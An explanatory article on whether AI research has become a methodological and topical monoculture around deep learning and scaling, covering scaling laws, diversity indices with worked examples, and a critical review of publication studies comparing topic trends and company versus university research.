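# Deep learning and scaling as a monoculture in AI research

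## What does it mean to call AI research a monoculture?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that can do tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Since about 2012, most researchers in the field have worked with one family of methods, deep learning. Since about 2020, many of them have also followed the strategy of making deep learning models larger and giving them more data and computing power. Critics call this situation a monoculture, a term from farming. A research monoculture is a field in which one approach gets most of the people, money and prestige, while the share going to rival approaches shrinks.

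### Deep learning, transformers and scaling

In deep learning, a programmer writes a procedure that trains an artificial neural network on examples, rather than writing the program's instructions directly. The network has many layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a number. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, start at random values. When the picture shows a two, the training algorithm strengthens the connections that raise the probability of "two" and weakens those that raise the probabilities of other digits. A technique called backpropagation calculates these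 changes, working from the last layer back to the first. Each change is tiny, but over millions or billions of examples the network becomes accurate without a programmer specifying what each digit looks like.

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is one design for such a network. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates how much each part of the input matters for interpreting every other part. In "the cup slid off the table because it was wobbly", attention can link "it" to the table. Most of the leading general-purpose models are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A large language model is usually a transformer. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text.

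Scaling means improving models mainly by adding parameters (the weights and other numbers adjusted during training), data and computing power ("compute"). It became a strategy because the improvements proved predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss, a score for prediction error, on text held back from training. Loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. It fell along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

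Some error will always remain, because even a perfect predictor cannot know what a writer will say next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore split the loss into an irreducible part and a reducible part that shrinks with compute. For the reducible part the scaling law is

reducible loss = k × C^(−b)

where C is the compute spent on training, and k and b are constants that researchers find by experiment. For language b is about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Images give a better return: Henighan and colleagues measured exponents between 0.1 and 0.19, so that ten times the compute removes 21% to 35%. The figure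 for language is rougher than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to the whole loss, and Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate how much of the loss on language is irreducible.

These laws were found by measurement, and for years nobody could derive them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offered the first theory that predicts the exponents for modern language models on real text, but it covers only the case in which data is the bottleneck. Loss is also only part of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. That stage has become more important. Bengio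 and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

### Earlier dominant approaches

Before deep learning, the dominant approach in AI research was symbolic AI, which led the field from the 1950s to the 1980s and builds systems from explicit rules, logic and stored knowledge. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules to facts that specialists had entered by hand. Expert systems worked on narrow tasks but failed badly when they needed a fact that nobody had entered. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the next quarter of a century as a time of competition among statistical methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks,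 support vector machines and neural networks. Each was popular for a time, and all were reasonably accurate by the standards of the day. As late as 2008, neural networks were a marginal area of research. Then in 2012 a network called AlexNet beat the previous year's winner of an image-recognition contest by ten percentage points. Its design differed little from networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in a well-known predecessor from 1998.

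Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* that enthusiasts hailed each earlier paradigm as a new age of AI, and that each eventually gave way to another. They warn that a dominant paradigm looks final to the researchers working in it, partly because its early champions talk about what it can do and its limits show only later, and partly because researchers are too busy exploiting it to ask what comes next. The warning is fair, but a handful of past successions cannot show that another is due, and progress has not stalled, as it usually does when a paradigm is in trouble. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. On a fixed set of test data from the company's own code, loss had been falling about seven times faster since early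 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Makers and users

Koch and Peterson call today's AI research an "epistemic monoculture", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge and how people get it. They are comparing it to farming, where growing a single crop can produce a large harvest but reduce biodiversity. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a different problem, *algorithmic* monoculture, in which many people or organisations rely on the same underlying model, so their decisions and mistakes become correlated. If all banks screened borrowers with one model, every bank would turn down an applicant whom the model wrongly rated as a bad risk. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) also uses the phrase "epistemic monoculture", but for the danger that reliance on AI tools will draw scientists in all disciplines towards the same few ways of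 knowing.

Both of these concern the users of AI, while a research monoculture concerns its makers, and either condition can exist without the other. A dozen companies might sell competing models that have different quirks and make different errors, even though all the models are transformers trained in much the same way. Conversely, a field with many rival methods might produce one product that everybody buys.

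### Where a field can be narrow

Even among the makers, "narrow" can refer to several things:

- The topics that papers address, such as translation, robotics or medical imaging. This is the level at which Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured diversity.
- The family of methods. Deep learning is one; symbolic AI and Bayesian statistics are others.
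- The design of models within a family. The transformer is one kind of neural network among several.
- The measure of success. Researchers may rank work by predictive accuracy alone, or weigh accuracy against explainability, thrift with data and theoretical soundness.
- The people and organisations that do the work. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most universities out.

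AI research has been narrow in different ways at different times. According to Koch and Peterson, in the symbolic era the American defence research agency DARPA gave large grants year after year to a small group of researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, who could not agree on what intelligence was or how to build it. During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers largely agreed that the goal was predictive accuracy, but they pursued it with a wide range of competing methods.

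AI research today can be broad in topics but narrow in method. Bengio and colleagues list language systems, image and video generators, robot controllers and predictors of molecular structure as types of general-purpose AI, and all of them are built on deep learning. Much of the reason is that one model design can handle many kinds of data. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues found that the transformer improved smoothly with scale on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematical problems, with only minimal adjustments for each. A survey of topics would count these as four different areas, even though they share a single model design. Evidence about the range of topics therefore cannot settle whether the field's methods are diverse or narrow.

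How finely to divide the methods is open to dispute. Reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use are real additions to the 2020 recipe, and there are more training techniques now than there were then. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the variety is mostly superficial, because the different methods use the product of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He means this as a description of how modern AI works rather than a criticism, but it is close to what critics mean when they say the field has one approach.

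### Three claims in one word

People who call AI research a monoculture usually claim that the field has narrowed, that it did so for reasons other than the better method winning, and that the narrowing is harmful. The typical story, as Klinger and colleagues tell it, has three steps, and each needs its own evidence. First, a powerful but flawed technology gains momentum among researchers and investors. Then researchers explore fewer ideas, which risks lock-in, meaning that the technology stays dominant because switching has become hard. Finally, people regret the choice when its full drawbacks appear.

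Once the level of analysis is clear, the narrowing of AI research can be measured by each method's share of the field. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on older statistical methods stayed roughly constant after 2013 while the number on deep learning rose sharply, so the older methods' share shrank as the field grew. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because a method can lose share without losing any researchers.

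The claim about causes is harder to test, because people disagree about whether to judge a method's merit in the conditions that happened to exist or in conditions that might have existed. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it was uniquely placed to benefit from large datasets and faster chips. A defender can agree and reply that the ability to turn more data and more chips into better results is what makes a method good. A critic can answer that the available chips and datasets were partly a matter of luck, an idea the computer scientist Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery, and that other methods might have succeeded with other equipment.

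The claim that the monoculture does harm is the hardest to establish. Some harms are visible, such as the electricity that large models consume and the difficulty of explaining their outputs, both of which Koch and Peterson mention. The larger alleged harm is that some discoveries were never made because the people who might have made them were working on something else, and no publication database records those missing discoveries. The claim about harm is also independent of the claim about causes. Deep learning might have won entirely on merit and still have left the field without a fallback, or it might have won by luck and turned out to be the best choice available. Koch and Peterson make all three claims, but they still treat the field's rapid progress as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to advance.

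### Why diversity might be worth having

The argument that a monoculture harms AI research depends on what a more varied field would provide. Klinger and colleagues give resilience, inclusion and creativity as reasons to value diversity.

Resilience means having something to switch to when the dominant technology disappoints. They compare deep learning to the combustion engine, which left society with few alternatives once the damage from carbon emissions became clear. The weaknesses they listed in 2020 included poor performance on material unlike the training data, but deep learning has since improved in this respect. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues acknowledge in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) that by mid-2026 models had come close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare them. This progress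 weakens the argument for keeping alternatives, but they could still serve as insurance against defects that nobody has found yet.

Klinger and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean that different users need different tools. Advertising and media companies have plenty of data, while schools have much less, and a doctor may need explanations that an opaque model cannot provide. Jensen and colleagues give an engineering example. Deep neural networks are poorly suited to small battery-powered devices because they use a lot of power. Chips that imitate how nerve cells physically work suit these devices better, but research on them is still sparse.

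Creativity is the reason researchers themselves tend to stress. New ideas often combine old ones from separate traditions, and a uniform field has fewer to combine. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, joined deep learning to the older technique of searching through a tree of possible moves. Lotfi and colleagues describe a longer sequence. Attention came out of work on machine translation, where researchers in computational linguistics had kept their own problems and standards for decades. The transformer extended attention, and AlphaFold2 then adapted the transformer to predict the shapes of proteins, work that earned a Nobel Prize in 2024. Nobody could have planned this sequence. But both examples date from after 2012, when deep learning already dominated the field, so a dominant method evidently does not end fruitful combinations.

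The three reasons also require different amounts of diversity. Insurance against failure requires an alternative mature enough to take over, and serving varied users requires several that work well now. A supply of ideas for later use requires much less, perhaps only a few stubborn people with somewhere to work. Neural networks survived their years out of favour in roughly this way. Geoffrey Hinton promoted them for decades despite near-universal scepticism, and between 1976 and 1986 he moved through four research institutions looking for an academic home for the work.

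## Have the topics of AI research narrowed?

People who say AI research has narrowed usually cite Klinger and colleagues, who in 2020 measured how widely the field's papers were spread across topics. They found that the spread grew quickly after 2012 and stopped growing around 2017. A field can stop broadening without getting narrower, and later studies disagree about which has happened, partly because researchers can measure diversity in several ways.

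### Measures of diversity

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* divides diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of types. Balance is how evenly the members are spread across those types. Disparity is how much the types differ from each other. A field with twenty topics but nearly all its papers on one of them has high variety and low balance. If the twenty topics are all small variations on image recognition, its disparity is low too.

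The simplest measures of balance need only each topic's share of the papers, written p. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

Herfindahl index = Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a field has four topics with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its papers. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.52. The index is the probability that two papers picked at random are on the same topic, so a higher index means less diversity.

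Shannon entropy goes the other way and rises with diversity:

Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The first field has an entropy of 1.28 and the second 0.94. The maximum for four topics is 1.39, when each has a quarter of the papers. Entropy gives more weight to small topics than the Herfindahl index does.

Neither formula takes account of what the topics are. The Rao-Stirling measure does, by multiplying the shares of every pair of topics by the distance between them, d:

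Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ (over all pairs of different topics, counting each pair in both orders)

One measure of topic diversity is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Researchers have to define that distance, and Klinger and colleagues treated two topics as close if they often appear in the same papers.

The Weitzman measure, which the economist Martin Weitzman devised to value the diversity of species, uses the distances and leaves out the shares. An algorithm joins the two closest topics into a group, then joins the next closest topics or groups, and continues until everything is in one tree. The measure is the sum of the distances at which the joins took place:

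Weitzman diversity = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁

where n is the number of topics and each h is the distance at one join.

To compare the measures, suppose the four topics are image recognition, video analysis, translation and question answering, in that order. Suppose also that the distance is 0.2 between the two vision topics, 0.2 between the two language topics, and 0.8 between any vision topic and any language topic. The Weitzman score is then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2, regardless of the topics' shares.

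| Measure | Shares 40/30/20/10 | Shares 70/10/10/10 | Shares 97/1/1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index (higher is less diverse) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Weitzman | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the last column almost everybody works on image recognition, but the Weitzman score has not changed because a few people still publish on the other three topics. It measures the range of topics a field still covers, while the other three measures depend on how work is distributed among topics. Those three are more relevant to a critic who worries that researchers are crowding into one area, and the Weitzman score is more relevant to someone who only wants old ideas to survive somewhere.

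In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) objected that the Rao-Stirling measure doesn't settle how to combine variety and balance. He preferred to measure the three parts separately, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, for balance. The coefficient is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic out of many has the entire share. The first two fields in the table score 0.25 and 0.45.

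### The 2020 study

Klinger and colleagues used data from arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before or instead of formally publishing them. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted there up to August 2020, which covered all sciences, and then had to decide which were about AI.

*Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay for policymakers from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes a study of around 100,000 arXiv papers. Just under 89,000 came from four of arXiv's own subject categories: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and two for machine learning, one under computer science and one under statistics. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, the researchers listed the 20 terms most typical of each category and used a language model to add words that appear in similar contexts. They then searched all the other abstracts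 and included papers that contained enough of these terms. They set the threshold by inspecting the results, since a loose one let in economics papers that also discuss agents and beliefs.

Klinger and colleagues then sorted the papers by topic without choosing the topics in advance. They used a topic model, a program that looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group contained "pandemic", "epidemic", "infected" and "virus", and another contained "ads", "click", "revenue" and "advertising". The model treats each paper as a mixture of such groups. It produced 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193 of them, leaving 557. Most of the removed topics appeared in more than a tenth of the papers and consisted of stock academic phrases, and others had only one or two words and made no clear sense.

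They then calculated diversity for each year with three measures, each in three versions:

- For balance, they used the Herfindahl index over all appearances of topics, the same index after assigning each paper to its main topic, and Shannon entropy.
- For the Weitzman measure, they used three different formulas for the distance between topics.
- For Rao-Stirling, they used two distance formulas, and then a third version that assigned each paper to its main topic.

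The balance and Rao-Stirling measures gave very similar curves, with diversity rising strongly after 2012 and staying flat from 2017. The Weitzman curves were smoother and mostly rose and levelled off earlier. In one version, the Weitzman score was still rising late in the decade before it dropped in 2020. Klinger and colleagues suspected that the drop came from incomplete data for 2020, because the measure adds up distances between topics and eight months of papers contain fewer topics than twelve.

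They plotted every curve in units of its own standard deviation so that measures with different scales could share a chart. This shows the shape of each trend well but not how large a rise was in absolute terms, so "strongly" here means strongly compared with the rest of the same curve.

Klinger and colleagues ran three robustness tests, each 20 times, with the number of topics chosen at random between 200 and 400. The first broadened the definition of AI to include papers that cited, or were cited by, a sample of 10,000 papers from the original collection. The second replaced the topic model with an older and more common one, latent Dirichlet allocation, on a sample of 50,000 papers. The third drew exactly 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, because 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018 and a topic model trained on such a collection might divide recent subjects more finely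 than older ones. In general, diversity still rose in the middle of the decade and then stagnated, and in some versions it fell. Some of the Weitzman curves again departed from this pattern, especially with the older topic model.

So the finding is stagnation, with decline in some versions of the calculation. Klinger and colleagues say "stagnated" in their summary, but in their conclusion they call the results "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing". The OECD essay goes further and reports a stagnation "and even decline" on the basis of "all metrics", which ignores the differences among the Weitzman curves. The essay also offers the best argument for treating stagnation as bad news. The number of papers grew enormously in those years, so one might have expected the range of subjects to widen. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much a growing field normally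 widens, so there is nothing to compare the stagnation with.

The study's appendix contains a better hint of real narrowing. Klinger and colleagues drew two networks of topics, one for 2013–2016 and one for 2019–2020, linking topics that appeared in the same papers. Between the two periods, the average path from one topic to another fell from 5.8 steps to 5.2, and the number of separate groups of topics fell from 13 to 10. The topics were moving closer together, as one would expect if they were coming to share techniques. Some of the change may be due to the larger number of papers, which gives any two topics more chances to appear together.

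### Studies since 2020

Several groups have since measured the topics of AI research using newer or larger collections of papers. All changed both the data and the method, so none is a strict replication.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) analysed AI research using 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021. It used a model with 150 topics that allows for differences between years and between journals and conferences. Over the period, 45 topics gained in popularity, 71 stayed roughly stable and 34 declined. The Gini coefficient of the topic shares fell until about 2012 and then rose, which means that AI research became more evenly spread across topics for two decades and less evenly spread after deep learning took off. The paper's main results, which concern how countries specialise, also held with 100 or 200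 topics.

Zhou and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier finding of a narrowing. The two studies are compatible for the years after 2017, but they conflict for 2012 to 2017, when balance was improving strongly on arXiv and already getting worse in journals and conferences. The most likely explanation is that arXiv was changing as well as AI. Only 6% of the AI papers in the 2020 study dated from 2012 or earlier. As whole research communities, such as computer vision and language processing, began posting on arXiv, the collection would have gained topics that had existed elsewhere for years. Drawing an equal number of papers from each year does not correct for this, because the early samples would still come from the few communities that used arXiv at the time. If so, the rise in balance after 2012 was partly due to arXiv's growing coverage, and the longer record of Zhou and colleagues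 is the better guide to that period. Their record also supports the idea of narrowing more strongly than the 2020 study does, but it measures only balance and stops in 2021, before the boom in large language models.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, which asked whether language models had changed scientific writing. They collected the full text of about 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, including some 440,000 in computer science. They measured topic diversity without a topic model, as the average difference in vocabulary between randomly chosen pairs of papers from the same year. The difference ranges from 0 (the same terms in the same proportions) to 1 (no terms in common). They calculated it once with ordinary words and once with technical terms taken from the titles and section headings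 of Wikipedia articles.

In mathematics and physics, the average distance hardly changed. In the health and life sciences it fell, but most of the fall in technical terms disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licensing, data sharing and authors' contributions, which journals had begun to require. In computer science, the apparent exception, the distance in technical terms shrank by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022, roughly seven times as fast as in physics, and by about 0.0011 a year afterwards. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this trend, which began well before ChatGPT, to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

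The fall is steady but small, totaling less than 0.02 over the decade. Two random papers share few terms to begin with, so nearly all the scores lie close to 1, and it is hard to say how much narrowing this change represents. The fall could reflect more uniform formatting, as in medicine. The share of computer science papers with a standard sequence of abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references rose from 25% to 55%, and Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases only from the biomedical papers. Longer papers might also overlap more by chance, but physics papers grew in length even faster up to 2022 and did not converge in the same way.

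A larger problem is that the study covers all of computer science, including databases, networks and cryptography. The average distance between papers can fall because AI papers are becoming more alike or because AI makes up a growing share of the field. Suppose AI grew from 30% to 60% of computer science papers. The chance that both papers in a random pair were about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, and the average distance would probably fall even if AI research stayed just as diverse. The result is therefore good evidence that computer science has become more uniform, but only suggestive evidence that AI research has.

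In their June 2026 study, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They extracted keywords from each paper, merged variant spellings and counted how many papers used each keyword each year. Some topics grew in sudden jumps. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of all accepted papers that year. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

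Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research effort has been consolidating around fewer themes. They did not calculate a diversity index, and a sudden surge in a topic does not necessarily lower diversity, because a new topic can make a field more varied. Their strongest evidence comes from ACL, the main conference on language processing. The share of ACL papers on the five largest topics grew every year, while older tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends, stagnated or shrank.

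But language-processing researchers have also moved some of their work away from ACL. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that ACL and its sister venues received about 80% of the papers by active researchers in the field from 2015 to 2020, but only 63% by 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%. A conference can look narrower because some of its subjects have moved to other venues. Khanbayov and Kurban's sample includes three of the large general conferences, so their totals are more reliable than their figures for any single conference.

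The clearest evidence against recent narrowing comes from *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 13,388 AI papers that users of the website Hugging Face had picked out as notable between May 2023 and April 2026. A language model gave each paper about three free-form topic labels. The Shannon entropy of the labels stayed around 7.9 bits each month, the entropy of about 240 equally common topics. Between 19 and 408 new topics appeared every month, with no sign that new topics were running out. Du and colleagues conclude that the frontier of AI research is "broadening, not converging".

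Flat entropy supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The free choice of labels may also make the field look more diverse than it is. The model might label the same subject "VLMs" in one paper and "vision-language models" in the next, which would count as two topics. The collection grew from 259 papers in its first month to a peak of 923, and more papers with free labels will usually mean more distinct labels, so one might expect entropy to rise even if researchers' interests stayed the same. When Du and colleagues merged similar labels, the five largest topics were large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models, multimodal language models and reinforcement learning. Three of the five are varieties of language model. The five topics' shares add up to 56%, though the sum appears to count a paper twice if it belongs to two of them. The sample also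 includes only papers that attracted votes, about 2% to 3% of what appears on arXiv. Du and colleagues found that unusual combinations of topics attract more votes, so the sample will tend to look more adventurous than the field as a whole.

The sources of ideas in AI research seem to be growing more diverse. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI research was relying more on outside disciplines and less on its own literature. However, a field could borrow widely and still apply those ideas to only a few problems.

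*When AI Meets Science* (2026) compared papers from 2004 to 2024 that used AI methods with papers that used other methods, across many disciplines. The AI-based papers were more concentrated in each discipline's five largest topics and had lower entropy. Perhaps AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. But the finding is about research that uses AI, so it is not evidence of whether AI research itself has narrowed.

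### Shares and numbers

All the measures of balance depend on shares, which can mislead in a growing field. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, and one of its topics grows from 300 to 1,000. The topic's share drops from 30% to 10%, even though its output has more than tripled. A Herfindahl index would reflect only the change in share. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

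AI research has grown so fast that a topic can lose share even as its number of papers rises. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that grew fivefold in that time would have lost share. Reinforcement learning grew almost ninefold, but its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five, established subjects such as optimisation kept high numbers of papers while their shares fell, and Khanbayov and Kurban warn against interpreting consolidation there as wholesale replacement. Koch and Peterson's finding that the older statistical methods held roughly steady in number is consistent with this.

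Some topics have shrunk outright, however. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024 across language processing, machine learning and computer vision. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in vision. The five that declined most were all in machine learning: classical inference, the theory of fairness, offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded data rather than by trial and error), the training of deep networks, and learning on graphs. Papers on classical machine-learning topics fell in number as well as in share. The training of deep networks also declined, so the losses were not limited to alternatives to deep learning. Offline reinforcement learning may not belong on the list. Khanbayov and Kurban, working from keywords, found that papers on it reached 1.6 times their 2022 level within the following three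 years, though the two studies cover different periods and conferences and use different rules for deciding what counts as the topic.

Whether a topic's share of research or its number of papers matters more depends on why one wants diversity. If the aim is to keep ideas available for later, the number matters more, and 1,000 papers a year is better than 300 whatever the percentage. To survive, a topic needs enough people to train students and review each other's papers, and that requirement does not grow just because a neighbouring field does. Klinger and colleagues suggest looking for this "minimum viable threshold" in future work, borrowing the idea from Weitzman's studies of endangered cranes. The share matters more to somebody who hopes that an alternative will soon overtake deep learning. Even if its paper count is rising, a topic with a falling share has a smaller part of the field's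 jobs, prizes and conference places, and newcomers are less likely to come across its ideas.

### One method under many labels

Topics can stay varied while methods converge, as the spread of the transformer from text to images and video has shown. Entropy can measure this difference. If four groups of researchers work on translation, speech, vision and robotics, each with its own method and a quarter of the papers, the entropy of both topics and methods is 1.39. If all four then adopt the same neural network design, the entropy of methods falls to zero while the entropy of topics stays at 1.39.

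Publication data contain some signs of this convergence. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) reports a study by Mohammad of the titles of language-processing papers. Their vocabulary had become more varied than in the 1980s, but "neural" had been the most common word since 2017. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of arXiv's category for neural computing lost ground during the 2010s, even as neural networks were taking over. They suggest that much of the new work on neural networks was being done within vision and language research, so the topic model classified it there. Zhou and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, was the largest topic in AI in the early 1990s and then lost that position, which could be misread as a decline in neural networks as a whole.

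Removing very common topics adds to the difficulty. Klinger and colleagues dropped most topics found in more than a tenth of the papers, because nearly all of them were stock phrases such as "using demonstrates previously reported". This is a sensible way to remove such phrases, but it could also remove evidence that a technique has spread through most of a field, because the technique would appear in more than a tenth of the papers too.

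Du and colleagues found that papers within a topic converged on the same techniques, even while the topic's label stayed the same. In papers on diffusion models, the transformer was replacing an older network design called the U-Net. Among papers on reinforcement learning, about 65% mentioned the training algorithm GRPO by early 2025. Less than a year earlier, a different technique had led with about 25%. Researchers dropped techniques quickly, which is not what one would expect of a stuck field, but at any one time many of them were using the same technique.

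Keyword counts can also make a field look narrower than it is. Much of the recent surge in papers on "large language models" comes from researchers studying old questions with new tools. Khanbayov and Kurban note that "pre-trained language models", a popular keyword until 2021, was later absorbed into the broader term. A translation researcher who replaces a dedicated system with a general language model may change keywords without changing the problem, and the paper is then counted under language models instead of translation.

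Keywords are somewhat more useful when they name a method directly. State space models are an alternative to the transformer that process long texts with less computation, because they carry forward a compact summary instead of comparing every word with every other. Khanbayov and Kurban found the keyword in 3 papers in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 42 in 2025, across four of the five conferences. That is fast growth for an alternative design, but the 2025 count is only about 0.2% of the papers accepted that year. Comparing the two designs by keyword still requires care, because papers that use a transformer often don't list it as a keyword, and state space models are themselves a form of deep learning.

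### Research that nobody publishes

Publication data exclude research that companies keep private. Klinger and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and guessed that the missing work was mostly applied. If so, their data would understate the diversity of AI research, since applications are spread over many subjects. The guess was reasonable when the large companies published most of their important results, but it is less safe now that they also keep secret some of the central research on how to build the best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size, design and training data.

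AI companies don't publish all their research, and nobody outside them can say which way this biases the record. The unpublished research might be narrower than what is published, with hundreds of people refining one method for training language models. It might also include new designs that a company has good reason to hide from competitors, in which case the public literature would make the field look more uniform than it is.

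Counting papers also gives a student's paper on logic programming the same weight as a company's report on its most expensive model. Money and computing power could therefore be much more concentrated in a few topics than papers are, and that concentration could have increased after 2017 without changing any of the curves described above. None of the studies tried to measure it. Doing so would require knowing what each line of work cost, and the companies that paid for the most expensive work hold most of the information about its cost.

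## Do companies make AI research narrower?

Companies publish AI research on fewer topics than universities do, and other researchers cite company papers more often. These facts alone don't show that companies have narrowed the field, although critics often infer that they have. The same pattern would appear if companies hired people who already worked on popular topics, or if companies found the best ideas first and everybody else followed.

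### Company papers and university papers

Klinger and colleagues, who found that topic diversity on arXiv stopped growing around 2017, also found that AI papers that involved a company were less diverse in topic than papers that did not. Larger collections usually contain more topics, so they compared random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, using papers from after 2015. They repeated the draw 30 times for every version of their three diversity measures, and the company samples were less diverse on average in all of them.

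Taking equal samples of company papers and other papers corrects for the number of papers but not for the number of organisations. A thousand company papers may come from a few dozen firms, and a thousand other papers from several hundred universities. Any small group of organisations would probably look narrow compared with the rest of the world.

Companies published relatively more than universities on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and ways to run neural networks on graphics chips. They published relatively less on medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, and the law and ethics of AI. They also published relatively less on symbolic techniques, evolutionary computing and statistical methods outside deep learning. Less predictably, autonomous driving was more of a university subject, while companies did relatively more work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered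 to fool a neural network.

To compare individual organisations, Klinger and colleagues fitted a regression to 188 of them, each with at least 75 AI papers, for the years 2018 to 2020:

diversity = α + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(papers) + β₃ × year + error

Here "company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so β₁ is the difference in diversity between a company and another organisation that published the same number of papers in the same year. A negative β₁ means companies are narrower. Three measures of diversity, each in three versions, gave 18 estimates of β₁, nine with a separate adjustment for every organisation and nine without.

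Fifteen of the 18 are negative, which sounds decisive. But all the estimates use the same organisations and overlapping measures, so they are nothing like 15 independent votes. Most are also too imprecise to rule out chance. The usual test divides an estimate by its standard error to get a t-value, and treats the result as statistically significant if the t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Only five of the 18 pass. They are spread over all three measures, but each comes from the third of that measure's three versions. (The published table puts at least one star for significance beside every estimate, including one with a t-value of −0.1, so a reader should ignore the stars.)

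Three of those five come from the models that adjust for each organisation, which are hard to interpret. No organisation in the data switches between being a company and being a university, so a model with its own term for Google cannot cleanly separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being Google. Of the nine estimates without this adjustment, eight are negative and two are significant. The regression results therefore agree in direction with the random samples, but they are much weaker evidence than the number of negative estimates suggests.

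More surprisingly, after adjusting for each organisation's output, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities outside the United States tended to do more varied research. The margins of error are wide, but if the ranking is roughly right, the field's main divide may be between a rich elite of universities and companies and everyone else.

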